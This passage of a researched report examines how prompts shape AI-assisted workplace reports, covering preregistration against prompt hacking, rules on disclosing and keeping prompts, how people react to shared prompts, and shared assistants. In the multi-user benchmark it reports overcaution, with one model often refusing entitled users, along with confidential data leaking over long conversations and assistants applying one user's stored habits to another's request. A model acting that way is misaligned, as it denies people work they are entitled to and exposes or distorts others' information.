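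The winning combination can look neutral. In one of their tests, models had to say whether each of 100 reviews of scientific papers was written by a person or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had access to capable language models, so the correct count of AI reviews was taken to be zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of them as AI-written when given a plain prompt and one review at a time, but 13% when given batches of ten. A reader who saw only the batch version would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

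Thomas and colleagues adapt preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their analysis before they collect data. Preregistration fails if the researcher can try every prompt on an available model before registering the best one, so they propose committing to use a model that has not yet been released. The researcher uses current models to choose the prompt, settings and analysis, then registers these with a timestamp and precise rules about which future models will count. The researcher then runs the main analysis on the first eligible model released.

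They tested this on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 configurations, meaning combinations of prompt wording, settings and batching. Besides the reviews, they used 100 pairs of food logs in which the same person recorded two consecutive days. No programme had taken place between the two days, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half of the time. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The measure of success was

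mitigation rate = hacks that failed on the next model / all hacks that had a next model to face.

In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the food task. Most of these models were already available, so the team also followed its own protocol by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

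The food result partly reflects chance. Tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Across all the models and configurations, about a quarter of the results reached 53%, so a configuration picked at random would have failed on the next model roughly three times in four, close to the 72.7% in the experiment. Searching for the best prompt on one model therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage on the next, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. But many of the food "hacks" were probably small random deviations that would not have lasted anyway. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance.

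More determined cheating reduced the protection somewhat. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researcher registered the configuration with the most extreme result so far, or the one that had worked most often. It blocked at least half when the researcher used only one provider's models, although some of those groups were very small. To test whether the protocol would hide true effects, Thomas and colleagues also created real differences in the food data by resampling the pairs. The next model detected these differences about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

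Waiting for a newer model would not be enough on its own. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, so a researcher without a commitment could have searched again. A researcher could also register many versions in private and reveal the one that worked. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or by publishing registrations after a delay. The median wait from a random registration date to the next eligible release would have been only about ten days.

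This method suits a company that uses a model for measurement, such as sorting thousands of customer comments into complaints and praise. It fits a board memo less well, because a memo contains many judgements in a single document, while the two tasks in the study had only two possible answers each. The company may also have no access to the newest model. The manager could still commit to her procedure in advance by giving the company secretary her prompt, the list of files and the planned number of runs before she sees any answer. Afterwards, she could report every verdict.

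### The case for showing prompts

A prompt is part of the method behind a report, much as the wording of a questionnaire is part of a survey. Bertran and colleagues call for researchers to disclose their prompts. For public bodies, the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public should be entitled to know the human prompts, the training data and the programming, because a chatbot's answer depends on all three. It compares this to the public's entitlement to know who helped to write a policy. By that reasoning, the prompts are a necessary part of the record but not all of it.

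Disclosure also discourages some of the strongest kinds of slant, such as a request to "find the figures that show we should close the northern depot". If the manager has to attach her prompts, she must show that request, drop it or hide it. Hiding it means making a false statement to the board, which someone might later be able to disprove from the company's logs. At present nobody asks for her prompts, so she can leave the request out without saying anything untrue.

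Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on the ChatGPT history of the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. He gave ChatGPT rules on data centres that another Georgia county had proposed and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. Wilkins (2026) reports in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* that the city council passed the result unanimously, and that one member praised it without knowing who had put it together. If the members had seen the prompt, they could have asked whether rules drafted for another county suited their city.

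In a later, more revealing prompt, the city manager told ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law" while drafting a reply to angry residents. According to Wilkins, he had not held the public hearing that state law required for a zoning decision. Nobody could have recovered his instruction from the finished email. It was one request among as many as 1,974 conversations, so an official who disclosed only some of them could easily have left it out.

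Even a genuine record may not settle how much AI influenced a decision. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) describes the only chat log from the state's ChatGPT trial that the state released to a reporter. An employee had asked for a summary of a think tank's article on housing, then asked whether its proposals had succeeded in other states. ChatGPT praised California, Oregon and Washington. The governor's later housing plan contained similar language. His administration said the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan, and housing advocates often propose the same reforms, so the resemblance proves little. The log does show that the employee started from one organisation's article and asked about successes but not failures. A colleague who saw the log while the plan was still a draft could have corrected both.

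### Rules on keeping and publishing prompts

Academic journals disagree about how much authors should disclose. The *American Journal of Political Science* requires authors to report which tasks they used AI for, the exact tool and version, and how people reviewed the output, but not their prompts (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*). The medical journal editors' committee, ICMJE, wants both the cover letter and the submitted work to describe how authors used AI (*Use of AI by Authors*). The publisher Elsevier requires authors who use AI in the research itself to describe that use in the methods section "in a reproducible way" (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues shows that a written description often falls short of that standard unless the code comes with it.

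Other journals ask for the prompts themselves. The surgical journal PJOHNS says in its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that authors should provide the full prompt that generated their results, the time and date of the query, and the tool and its version. The date helps a reader work out which model answered, but a single prompt doesn't rule out the selection described above. JMIR Publications, which publishes medical journals, goes furthest by asking authors to keep all their original prompts, responses and transcripts, and to submit every AI conversation they used in preparing the manuscript as an appendix. It states that this is to let readers judge how much of the text came from AI. The appendix could also help readers find discarded attempts, if authors include their unsuccessful conversations.

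Public bodies also have to decide whether a prompt is an official record. The US National Archives told agencies in August 2026 that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record (*Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*). A prompt is likely to be a record if someone saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. Research questions that an employee types and never uses are probably not records.

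Even a prompt that counts as a record may not be kept. According to the National Archives, some AI records are "intermediary", meaning that an employee used them to create a later record, and agencies may destroy them as soon as the later record exists. An agency could therefore lawfully destroy the prompts behind a report before anyone has reason to question the report. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that when agencies fail to create records of their AI use, they effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

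The UK's position is more open. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, treats work prompts and the answers to them as information the public can request. Under the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, a public authority whose AI tool stores past conversations must search that tool when a request covers them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), an early release, contains the prompts Kyle entered in his official role when he was the minister in charge of the department, along with ChatGPT's responses.

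US states have reached different answers. In North Carolina, officials must release prompts and outputs on request unless an exception applies, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. In Washington State, a reporter obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations. According to WPSU, these records led to the discovery that many AI-generated documents lacked the label state guidelines required.

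Kentucky and Pennsylvania have allowed public offices to withhold such conversations. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) concerned a journalist's request for the ChatGPT histories of the Louisville mayor's office. The Attorney General decided that the prompts were like an employee's notes, which state law exempts. He classed the outputs as preliminary drafts because the city's policy required a person to review everything the AI produced. In a note to the decision, he left open the possibility that an output could count as a final document elsewhere. In February 2026 Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records largely accepted similar arguments from the governor's office. However, a lawyer for the state's news association told WPSU that chats remain public unless an agency proves that an exemption applies.

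Human review is supposed to make AI-assisted work more accountable, but under the Kentucky decision, the promise of review was the reason the public could not see what the reviewers in Louisville had received. Anyone who wants to know whether a reviewer caught an invented figure needs to compare the final version with the draft, which is exempt from disclosure.

Keeping prompts also takes work. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* recommends that agencies decide which outputs to keep based on risk, along with their prompts, inputs and sources. It warns that AI systems are generally poor at managing records. The UK's Information Commissioner likewise advises authorities to move official material out of the AI tool into their own record system and set how long to keep it. A company that wants its board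 to be able to look up a prompt next year would need a similar arrangement, since the manager may delete her chat history or leave the firm before then.

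## How people react when prompts are shared

A company that keeps every prompt may still gain little from sharing them unless colleagues read and use them, and employees keep using AI well when they expect others to see their prompts. Researchers have studied both conditions, but mostly by asking people what they prefer, how comfortable they feel and how much they trust a text.

### Seeing a colleague's prompts

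In *Show Me Your Prompts!*, Joshi and Yeh (2026) studied eight pairs of people who already knew each other as they wrote short persuasive essays in a shared online document. Each pair brainstormed together, then one partner wrote a paragraph for about four minutes while the other watched, and then they swapped. To use the AI model, the writer selected a passage, typed a prompt in a comment beside it and accepted the new text. Every pair tried four versions of the editor, which differed in how much they showed the watching partner.

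| What the watching partner saw | Overall rank | People who ranked it first or second | How well they could follow their partner's thinking (median, 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI use | 4 | 0 of 16 | 2 |
| A note saying "Generated by AI" | 3 | 6 of 16 | 3 |
| The prompt and the original passage, once the writer accepted the text | 1 | 16 of 16 | 6 |
| Everything, as the writer typed it | 2 | 10 of 16 | 7 |

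The version people liked most is also the closest to attaching a prompt to a finished memo. A note saying only that a model wrote the text, which is all many workplace policies ask for, helped people follow their partner's thinking far less than the prompt did. One participant said the note increased distrust because it revealed the model's involvement but didn't help anyone judge the text.

The last column records how well people felt they understood their partner. Joshi and Yeh did not test whether that understanding was correct or count the errors people found. Five participants said they wanted to double-check passages the AI had written, and one was glad to show AI use so that their partner could correct any mistakes. These comments express only an intention to check, and a persuasive essay contains few claims that anyone could prove wrong.

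Four participants thought that sharing prompts improved trust between partners or that hiding them damaged it. These partners knew that both of them were using AI, and could see from a shared prompt how the other person had used it. The trust penalty for disclosing AI use concerns people learning that a colleague has used AI at all, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

An older experiment, *CoPrompt* (Feng, Yen and colleagues, 2023), involved work closer to a business report. Twelve people analysed data in pairs by writing prompts that GPT-4 turned into code. Each pair spent one session in the CoPrompt editor, which showed both partners' prompts and their history, and another in an ordinary shared code editor with an AI assistant. CoPrompt also let people link a prompt to their partner's work so that the model could take that work into account.

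The pairs finished in 23.2 minutes on average with CoPrompt and 26.8 without it. They rated their understanding of each other's prompts at 5 out of 7 with CoPrompt, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary editor. The median number of code corrections due to a missing requirement fell from 36 to 2, and corrections of wrong variables fell from 9.5 to 2. Feng and colleagues credit these two reductions mainly to the feature that connected prompts, so displaying the prompts alone might have achieved much less. They did not check whether the finished analyses were correct.

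Participants sometimes could not work out from the prompt alone what a partner intended, and relied instead on a step-by-step explanation of the code, which CoPrompt could generate.

### Whether prompts help readers catch errors

No published experiment appears to have compared how many faults people find in AI-written reports with and without seeing the prompts. The closest evidence comes from software, where programmers routinely review each other's code before a company uses it.

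In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short code files while a device tracked their eye movements. Labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool and quoted a prompt, although people had written all of the code. Each passage was labelled for some reviewers and not for others, so the researchers could isolate the label's effect.

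Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. On one complex 25-line passage, they spent about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more time. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they did not read it more closely. Many reviewers said they had examined the labelled code more thoroughly, so their own accounts were unreliable.

Fourteen reviewers reported using the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the tool had done what the programmer asked. Seven treated it as documentation and read it first to learn what the code was for. The other two did both. One reviewer noticed a mismatch and asked whether the programmer had intended the code to work that way.

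Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but chose not to measure how many the reviewers found. The label and the prompt always appeared together, so the extra time may have been a reaction to the mention of AI rather than to the prompt.

Comparing the output with the prompt can reveal only failures to do what the asker wanted. In the eye-disease study, it could have exposed the code that included the number of injections against the investigators' instructions. It would not help much with the depot memo, which does what the manager asked. The weakness is in the manager's question, and a director who judges the memo against the prompt may be reassured that they match. To notice the problem, the director has to criticise the prompt itself, as one of Khojah's reviewers did when he wrote that a prompt was unclear.

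A fuller record might help more, but that is also untested. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared the record of an AI agent's run with 11 things code reviewers need to know. The record directly shows which model did the work and what task prompt it received. It gives partial evidence on most of the others, such as whether the agent tested its final version and wrote those tests itself.

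Estes and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such evidence improves human review. They plan an experiment in which reviewers see the changed code alone, with the raw record, or with a short summary that refers to the record. They will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes.

Extra information about an answer may not always help reviewers. Estes and colleagues cite a study in which automated reviewers that read the agent's record got better at choosing between pieces of code, although the agent's stated reasoning could mislead them. In another study they cite, the full record did not produce the best balance between catching faulty code and accepting sound code. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, AI explanations made people worse at detecting errors.

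### Lower trust and more checking

Showing how AI contributed to a text can make people trust it less, which may be an improvement if they also check it more. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and checking among news readers. They recruited 40 people and excluded six who had overlooked a disclosure. The remaining 34 each read 12 short articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written.

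Participants read four articles in each of three sessions. Nobody saw a disclosure in the first session. In the next two, one group saw one line about the AI's role, and the other saw a paragraph with a list of the AI's tasks, a statement that a person had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors. Neither group saw the prompts, so the experiment tests the effect of detail about AI use in general.

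Readers rated each article's fairness, accuracy and freedom from bias, and could spend a token to see its source. Tokens were unlimited, but readers believed they had only a few and that spending one meant giving up a later check. At the end of each session, they decided whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
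| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The drop in trust was statistically clear only for lifestyle articles, where the average fell from 9.94 with no disclosure to 9.18 with the detailed paragraph. On political articles, trust hardly changed, but readers who saw the paragraph checked more, spending 0.54 tokens per article, up from 0.37.

To see why some loss of trust can be worthwhile, suppose a director is deciding whether to have the 10% in the depot memo checked. Checking is worth its cost when

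p × d × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that the figure is wrong enough to change the decision, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* is the loss from acting on the error and *c* is the cost of the check. If 25% of the business left, the company would have spent £0.9 million on the closure for nothing. Say the director puts the chance of this at only 5%, and expects calls to the main customers to reveal it four times out of five. The calls are then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £900,000, or £36,000, and would probably cost a few hundred pounds in staff time.

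A director who is 95% sure of the memo should therefore still ask for the calls. If the prompt makes her uneasy enough to ask, the company loses little if the memo is sound and could avoid an expensive mistake if it is not. Lower trust is much less useful if nobody checks the report, because it counts equally against good and bad reports. The fall in subscriptions may be an example, since readers turned away from an outlet after learning more about its use of AI, although nobody had shown them that its articles were wrong.

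The rise in checking is also hard to interpret. A token revealed only the name of the original news organisation and the headline of its article, so readers could not use it to find a misreported fact. In interviews, 22 readers said they had spent a token because the topic interested them, while 19 mentioned trust. Some spent one because they had reached the last article. The session without disclosures always came first, so part of the increase may have come from readers getting used to the tokens.

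About two thirds of the readers preferred the detailed paragraph, even though it was associated with lower trust scores. Of the 11 who preferred one line, eight suggested letting readers open further details on request. Khojah and colleagues recommend the same for prompts, so that reviewers see them only when needed. A board memo could have a sentence on the first page about how the manager used AI, and a link to the prompts for any director who wants to investigate.

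### Who sees the prompts

Employees seem to care more about who can see their AI conversations than about how much those people see. In *InquiryBits*, Morris and Maes (2026) tested a prototype that tells colleagues when they have been asking an AI about similar problems. Each of the 80 participants, who all used AI at work at least weekly, imported a real work conversation, and the prototype simulated a match with a colleague. Participants saw either a topic label or a label with a summary, and decided whether to share it.

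The amount of detail made no significant difference to how often participants shared, but their comfort varied widely with the audience. Average comfort was 5.97 for close collaborators, 5.45 for the immediate team, 3.80 for the department and 2.65 for the whole company (higher numbers mean more comfort). One participant worried about feeling "like a fraud" for asking about something a colleague might expect them to know already.

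Participants chose to share in 92.5% of the trials, but Morris and Maes attribute much of this to curiosity about the prototype. Asked whether they would use such a system if it existed, 32% said yes and 47% said yes with conditions, mostly about privacy and control. The study measured willingness and comfort in a simulation where nobody else would read the conversation. It also offered only labels and summaries, so it does not show that people would be equally indifferent between a summary and their actual prompts.

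In Joshi and Yeh's experiment, where partners could see each other's prompts, half of the 16 participants described some discomfort. Six worried that their partner would think their prompts were poor, although only one admitted to judging a partner's prompts. Five considered prompting private. One participant enjoyed seeing a partner's thoughts in real time, "but not if they can see mine". Average comfort ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions, but a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

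Sharing prompts is probably harder with someone more senior. Five of the 16 participants said they might feel less comfortable sharing prompts with someone who had power over them, such as a supervisor. All the pairs in the study knew each other, and nearly all the participants were already comfortable writing with other people. A board is both senior to the manager and outside her immediate team, which are the features people seem to like least in someone who sees their prompts.

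### Prompts written for an audience

An employee who expects others to read a prompt may put more thought into it. One of Joshi and Yeh's participants felt obliged to use proper prompts once a partner could see them. In the depot case, the same pressure might lead the manager to replace "underperforming" with the depot's actual results. But employees who know their prompts are visible can also ask the AI fewer questions, or ask them where colleagues can't see.

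Both reactions appear in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of people in South Korea who share AI accounts with family, friends, colleagues or strangers. It surveyed 245 users and interviewed 36. Privacy was a common unwritten rule, yet 30 of the 36 admitted to looking at other people's chats. Because they expected others to read theirs, they wrote more politely, avoided sensitive subjects and deleted conversations. Some opened separate free accounts for questions they did not want others to see.

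Sharing prompts also had advantages. One person who used to ask the AI simply to shorten a text began to specify by how much after seeing another user's prompts. Five of Joshi and Yeh's participants likewise thought they could learn from a partner's prompts. Others in the Korean study wrote prompts to make a good impression, for instance by polishing the English in a language exercise. Visible prompts can therefore be weaker evidence of how a person normally works.

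People may not always be most at ease sharing with those they know best. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees preferred to share an account with strangers because close friends made them self-conscious. The difference from Morris and Maes may arise because many of these chats were personal. Strangers who split the cost of an account also have no influence over each other's careers, unlike colleagues elsewhere in the same company.

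Employees' use of private accounts is a serious problem for visible prompts. The manager could test leading questions on her own phone until she knew which arguments favoured closure, then type a balanced request that included those arguments into the company's assistant. The board would see only the balanced request, and the company's logs would not show the earlier testing. If she uploaded the depot's accounts to a free service, the company might also lose control of them. No study has measured how often employees would switch to private accounts if they had to show their prompts.

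However, experimental evidence suggests that being watched can make AI-assisted work less accurate. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to sort images into categories. For each image, they gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's rating would help decide who got better-paid work later. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

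Workers whose reliance on AI was visible switched answers in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and they were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They spent longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. This happened even though all workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected accuracy. In another condition, workers also learned that the evaluator had been assured of their good record, but the effect remained.

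Their worry was reasonable. Almog later rehired some of the workers to rate others, and tied their pay to the accuracy of the person they were eventually paired with. These evaluators still marked people down for using AI. On average, accepting three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer. The evaluators saw how often a worker relied on the AI but saw no prompts, and sorting images is much simpler than advising a board. But an employee who wants to look independent might similarly avoid asking the AI to check a calculation, which would make the report worse.

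The fear of looking ignorant is particularly relevant, because prompts often reveal what a person does not know. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, used an AI model to classify 1,250 interviews about AI at work. In 93% of the interviews that touched on AI covering up a worker's uncertainty, the worker was creating or accepting that concealment. People were much more careful about being able to stand behind the finished work, for example by checking its references. A manager may be willing to defend her memo to the board but reluctant to show that she had to ask what a break clause was.

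Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that if everyone is required to disclose everything, people will make disclosures that meet the rules while the concealment continues. The interviews in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) suggest how this happens. One employee hid AI use from older colleagues because it was "best not to agitate them". Such concealment also prevents others from learning. Another interviewee had assumed that a colleague wrote high-level reports without AI, "from his head".

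Teachers face a similar choice about how much to see of students' conversations with AI. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) warns that showing instructors the full chats could discourage students from seeking help, and proposes showing summaries by default. An early evaluation with instructors and students suggested that this eased privacy concerns. A summary would suit a manager who wants to know where her staff are struggling, but it would suit a board less well because it could leave out the word "underperforming" or the fact that the request named only closure.

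Van Nuenen and colleagues want organisations to specify which parts of a person's involvement must stay open to inspection, and who may inspect them. For the depot memo, a company could require the manager to share the prompts that produced the analysis but let her keep her background questions private. She would then have an incentive to classify her most leading prompts as background questions, and only she could tell the difference.

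## Several people prompting one assistant together

An employee who chooses which prompts to disclose after a report is finished can leave out the most leading ones. Joint prompting makes that harder, because colleagues take part while the model is still producing the report. Most research on joint prompting describes how groups work together and does not measure whether their reports contain fewer errors.

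### How a shared assistant works

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, lets people prompt Claude together in Slack, a workplace messaging app. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each Slack channel has one Claude for everybody in it. A colleague types "@Claude" and a request, and the model breaks the job into stages, works through them and posts the result in the thread. Others can watch the work and take over the conversation where the last person left off. Anyone in the company's Slack workspace can do this by default, but the company can limit it to certain people, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Tag*.

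The assistant's access depends on the channel, not on who is asking. In *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, Anthropic reasons that no one person's permissions would always suit a task that several people are steering, so an administrator gives the assistant its own accounts for each channel. A member can therefore ask it to read something they have no right to open themselves. If the assistant in the depot channel could read the payroll, the depot's supervisor could ask what every colleague earns. Anthropic's answer is that administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member is allowed to see. The company that runs the depot would also have to accept that the supervisor, whose job is at stake, will read the whole discussion about closing it.

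The assistant also has a shared memory, with notes for each channel. According to Anthropic's *How it works*, it reads notes from public channels when working in any other channel of the workspace. Anyone in a channel can save, read or correct its notes, but Anthropic warns that Claude decides what to keep unless someone tells it explicitly. If the finance director calls the northern depot a drain on the group in a public channel, that remark could become a note that influences a memo months later.

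These arrangements do not settle whose view the assistant should follow if the manager wants the case for closing the depot and the sales director wants an even-handed comparison. An administrator can write standing instructions for the channel, which could settle such disagreements in advance. The arrangements also do not settle who accepts the result, since any participant could copy the memo out of the thread and send it to the board. Administrators can at least consult a log of everything Claude did and who requested each task, which would show who asked for the memo.

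OpenAI's current equivalent is looser. Teams can share a project, and ChatGPT can draw on all the project's chats, files and custom instructions when it answers (OpenAI, *Projects in ChatGPT*). OpenAI also built group chats, in which the model followed a conversation among several people and decided when to reply (OpenAI, *Group chats in ChatGPT*). But it is withdrawing them, and nobody has been able to start a new one since 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*).

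### What colleagues can contribute

The strongest argument for joint prompting is that colleagues know different things. Suppose the depot's supervisor points out in the thread that last year's running costs include a one-off repair of £0.1 million. That cost would not recur, so the net annual saving from closing the depot falls from £0.3 million to £0.2 million, and the closure takes four and a half years to pay for itself instead of three. The sales director can add the missing customer letter, and either of them can challenge the wording of the request while the memo is still a draft.

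In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) gave 14 small teams a shared document editor for a week. The 30 participants were mostly university staff and students. Anyone could mention an AI agent in a comment, and the agent replied in the same thread. A person had to accept each suggestion before it changed the document.

The teams accepted 136 suggestions that an agent had made in reply to a comment, and someone other than the commenter accepted 48 of them. But teams seldom discussed the suggestions in the document. Of the 90 comment threads that Lehmann and colleagues classified, 57 consisted of one request and one reply from the AI, and other teammates joined an exchange with the AI in only six. Some discussion probably took place elsewhere, because most teams also used other tools to communicate.

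In *When Teams Embrace AI*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2024) watched nine pairs of students and recent graduates design stage sets inspired by a Dylan Thomas poem. In most pairs, one partner typed while the other watched a shared screen, and together they worked out prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Partners helped each other turn vague ideas into usable words, and sometimes changed each other's minds. One participant said she would probably have dismissed a set of images if working alone, but reconsidered after hearing her partner's interpretation. Another pair could not agree, so they had ChatGPT write both ideas as stories and reached a compromise by comparing them.

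Working together also had drawbacks. One participant became more cautious, to avoid making mistakes in front of a partner. Another complained that the pair had spent too much time on how to use the tool and too little on the content. A similar problem would arise in the depot thread if four managers spent an hour wording the request and did not ring any customers.

Neither study shows that joint prompting makes a report more accurate. Lehmann and colleagues recorded how teams used the editor and what they thought of it. A stage design has no correct answer, so it can't be scored for accuracy. One of Han's participants said that results would seem "more reliable" if somebody else could check them too, but this comment concerns trust, not accuracy, because the results would seem just as reliable if that person checked them badly.

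### When colleagues disagree

A shared assistant acts on behalf of several people, called principals, whose wishes may conflict. This is known as the multi-principal problem, and most assistants were not designed for it. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants' memory, permissions and goals often still revolve around one user after other people become involved. One risk they describe is that the assistant treats another person's words as the user's own.

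Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this to training. The standard format for training conversations has a single role for the human side, called "user", so when several colleagues write, the software usually passes their messages to the model as one block of text with names attached. The researchers express the task that a shared assistant faces as choosing the action *a* that gives the highest value of

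Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a),

where Uᵢ(a) is how well the action serves person *i* and wᵢ is the priority that person receives. The action must also respect rules about authority and confidentiality.

Suppose a memo in favour of closing is worth 0.9 to the operations manager and 0.2 to the sales director, while a balanced memo is worth 0.6 to each. If both people count equally, the balanced memo wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If the manager counts double, the closure memo wins by 2.0 to 1.8. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each person counts, which nobody does in an ordinary thread. The formula doesn't measure whether either memo is correct, except to the extent that the people involved want a correct one.

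Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models in three invented office situations, with rules that fixed the priorities in advance:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Several people send requests at once. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks for help to continue it. The model has to pick out the requests it should follow, with the more senior person prevailing in a conflict, and then carry them out.
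- **Confidential information.** The model guards something sensitive, such as salary records, over as many as ten rounds of conversation. It must help the people who are entitled to the information and refuse the others, some of whom lie about their authority.
- **Coordination.** The model arranges a meeting among people who may reveal when they are free only if it asks them.

The score for picking out the right requests is

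F₁ = 2 × (valid requests the model accepted) / (all requests it accepted + all valid requests).

A model that accepts all three valid requests, plus one it should have refused, scores 6/7, or about 86 out of 100. The table gives results out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Picks the right requests | Carries them out | Protects confidential information | Helps those entitled to it | Arranges a valid meeting |
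|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 47.6 |

Nearly every model was worse at carrying out requests when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 when the requests were compatible and 86.8 when they clashed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62. Several models also became worse at protecting confidential information in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's score for this fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever revealed confidential information, but it often refused to share it with people who had a right to know.

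Coordination was the hardest task. A follow-up with four older models kept the same people and calendars but had one organiser speak for the whole group. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of who had said what. For the depot memo, the most dependable arrangement might therefore be for one person to collect everyone's facts and enter them together. That person would probably be the operations manager, who would then regain some of the control that joint prompting was supposed to share.

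Deferring to the more senior person is a suitable way to settle conflicting orders but a bad way to settle disagreements about facts. The manager is more senior, but only the supervisor knows about the repair bill. Yang, Zhu and colleagues say that the hierarchy is a setting of their test, not a recommendation, and that a company should base authority on explicit policy. At least one model had some bias towards senior job titles that did not come from the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points when the instructions gave the top authority to people with junior job titles, while three other models were unaffected.

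All the people in these tests were simulated, and invented scenarios cannot reflect the norms of every workplace. The scores also measure only whether a model obeyed the stated rules, so a model could score 100 on all of them and still help a group write a memo with a wrong estimate.

### When one colleague's habits affect another's answer

Sharing an assistant can introduce errors even if nobody disagrees. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what they call unintentional cross-user contamination, in which an assistant retains information that was right for one person and applies it to another person's request, where it is wrong.

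In the simplest example, one user asks how many patients a hospital had last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant stores the exchange. A later user asks the same question, meaning the previous calendar year, and receives the count for the past 12 months without being told that the definition has changed.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of contamination. The assistant can carry over a meaning, as in this example, or a way of processing data, such as rounding costs to the nearest whole number. It can also carry over a procedure. In one test, a user agreed that the assistant should ignore messages containing web links when it counted activity in a Slack workspace. The assistant then left those messages out when another user asked for a ranking by total messages.

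Yang, Li and colleagues measured the effect in two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace by running each later task with and without the earlier exchange in the assistant's memory. The earlier exchange changed the result in 60% and 71% of runs on the databases and 57% on Slack. These figures do not measure how often contamination occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers chose related tasks where each habit could do harm. All the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

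The kind of failure matters more to a reader. On one hospital database, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, and in the remaining 2% the assistant returned nothing. On the other database, where the data had a more complicated structure, 59% of the failures were confident wrong answers, and in 41% the assistant returned nothing.

The researchers had a model remove personal preferences and definitions from each exchange before storing it. Contamination on Slack fell from 57% to 6%. On the databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the assistant had also stored code from earlier answers, which still reflected those preferences and definitions.

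Labelling each memory with its owner does not fully solve the problem either. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) instructed models to treat the current user's preferences as authoritative and other people's as weak hints. The models still sometimes acted on the wrong person's preferences, for example by following another user's naming convention in code.

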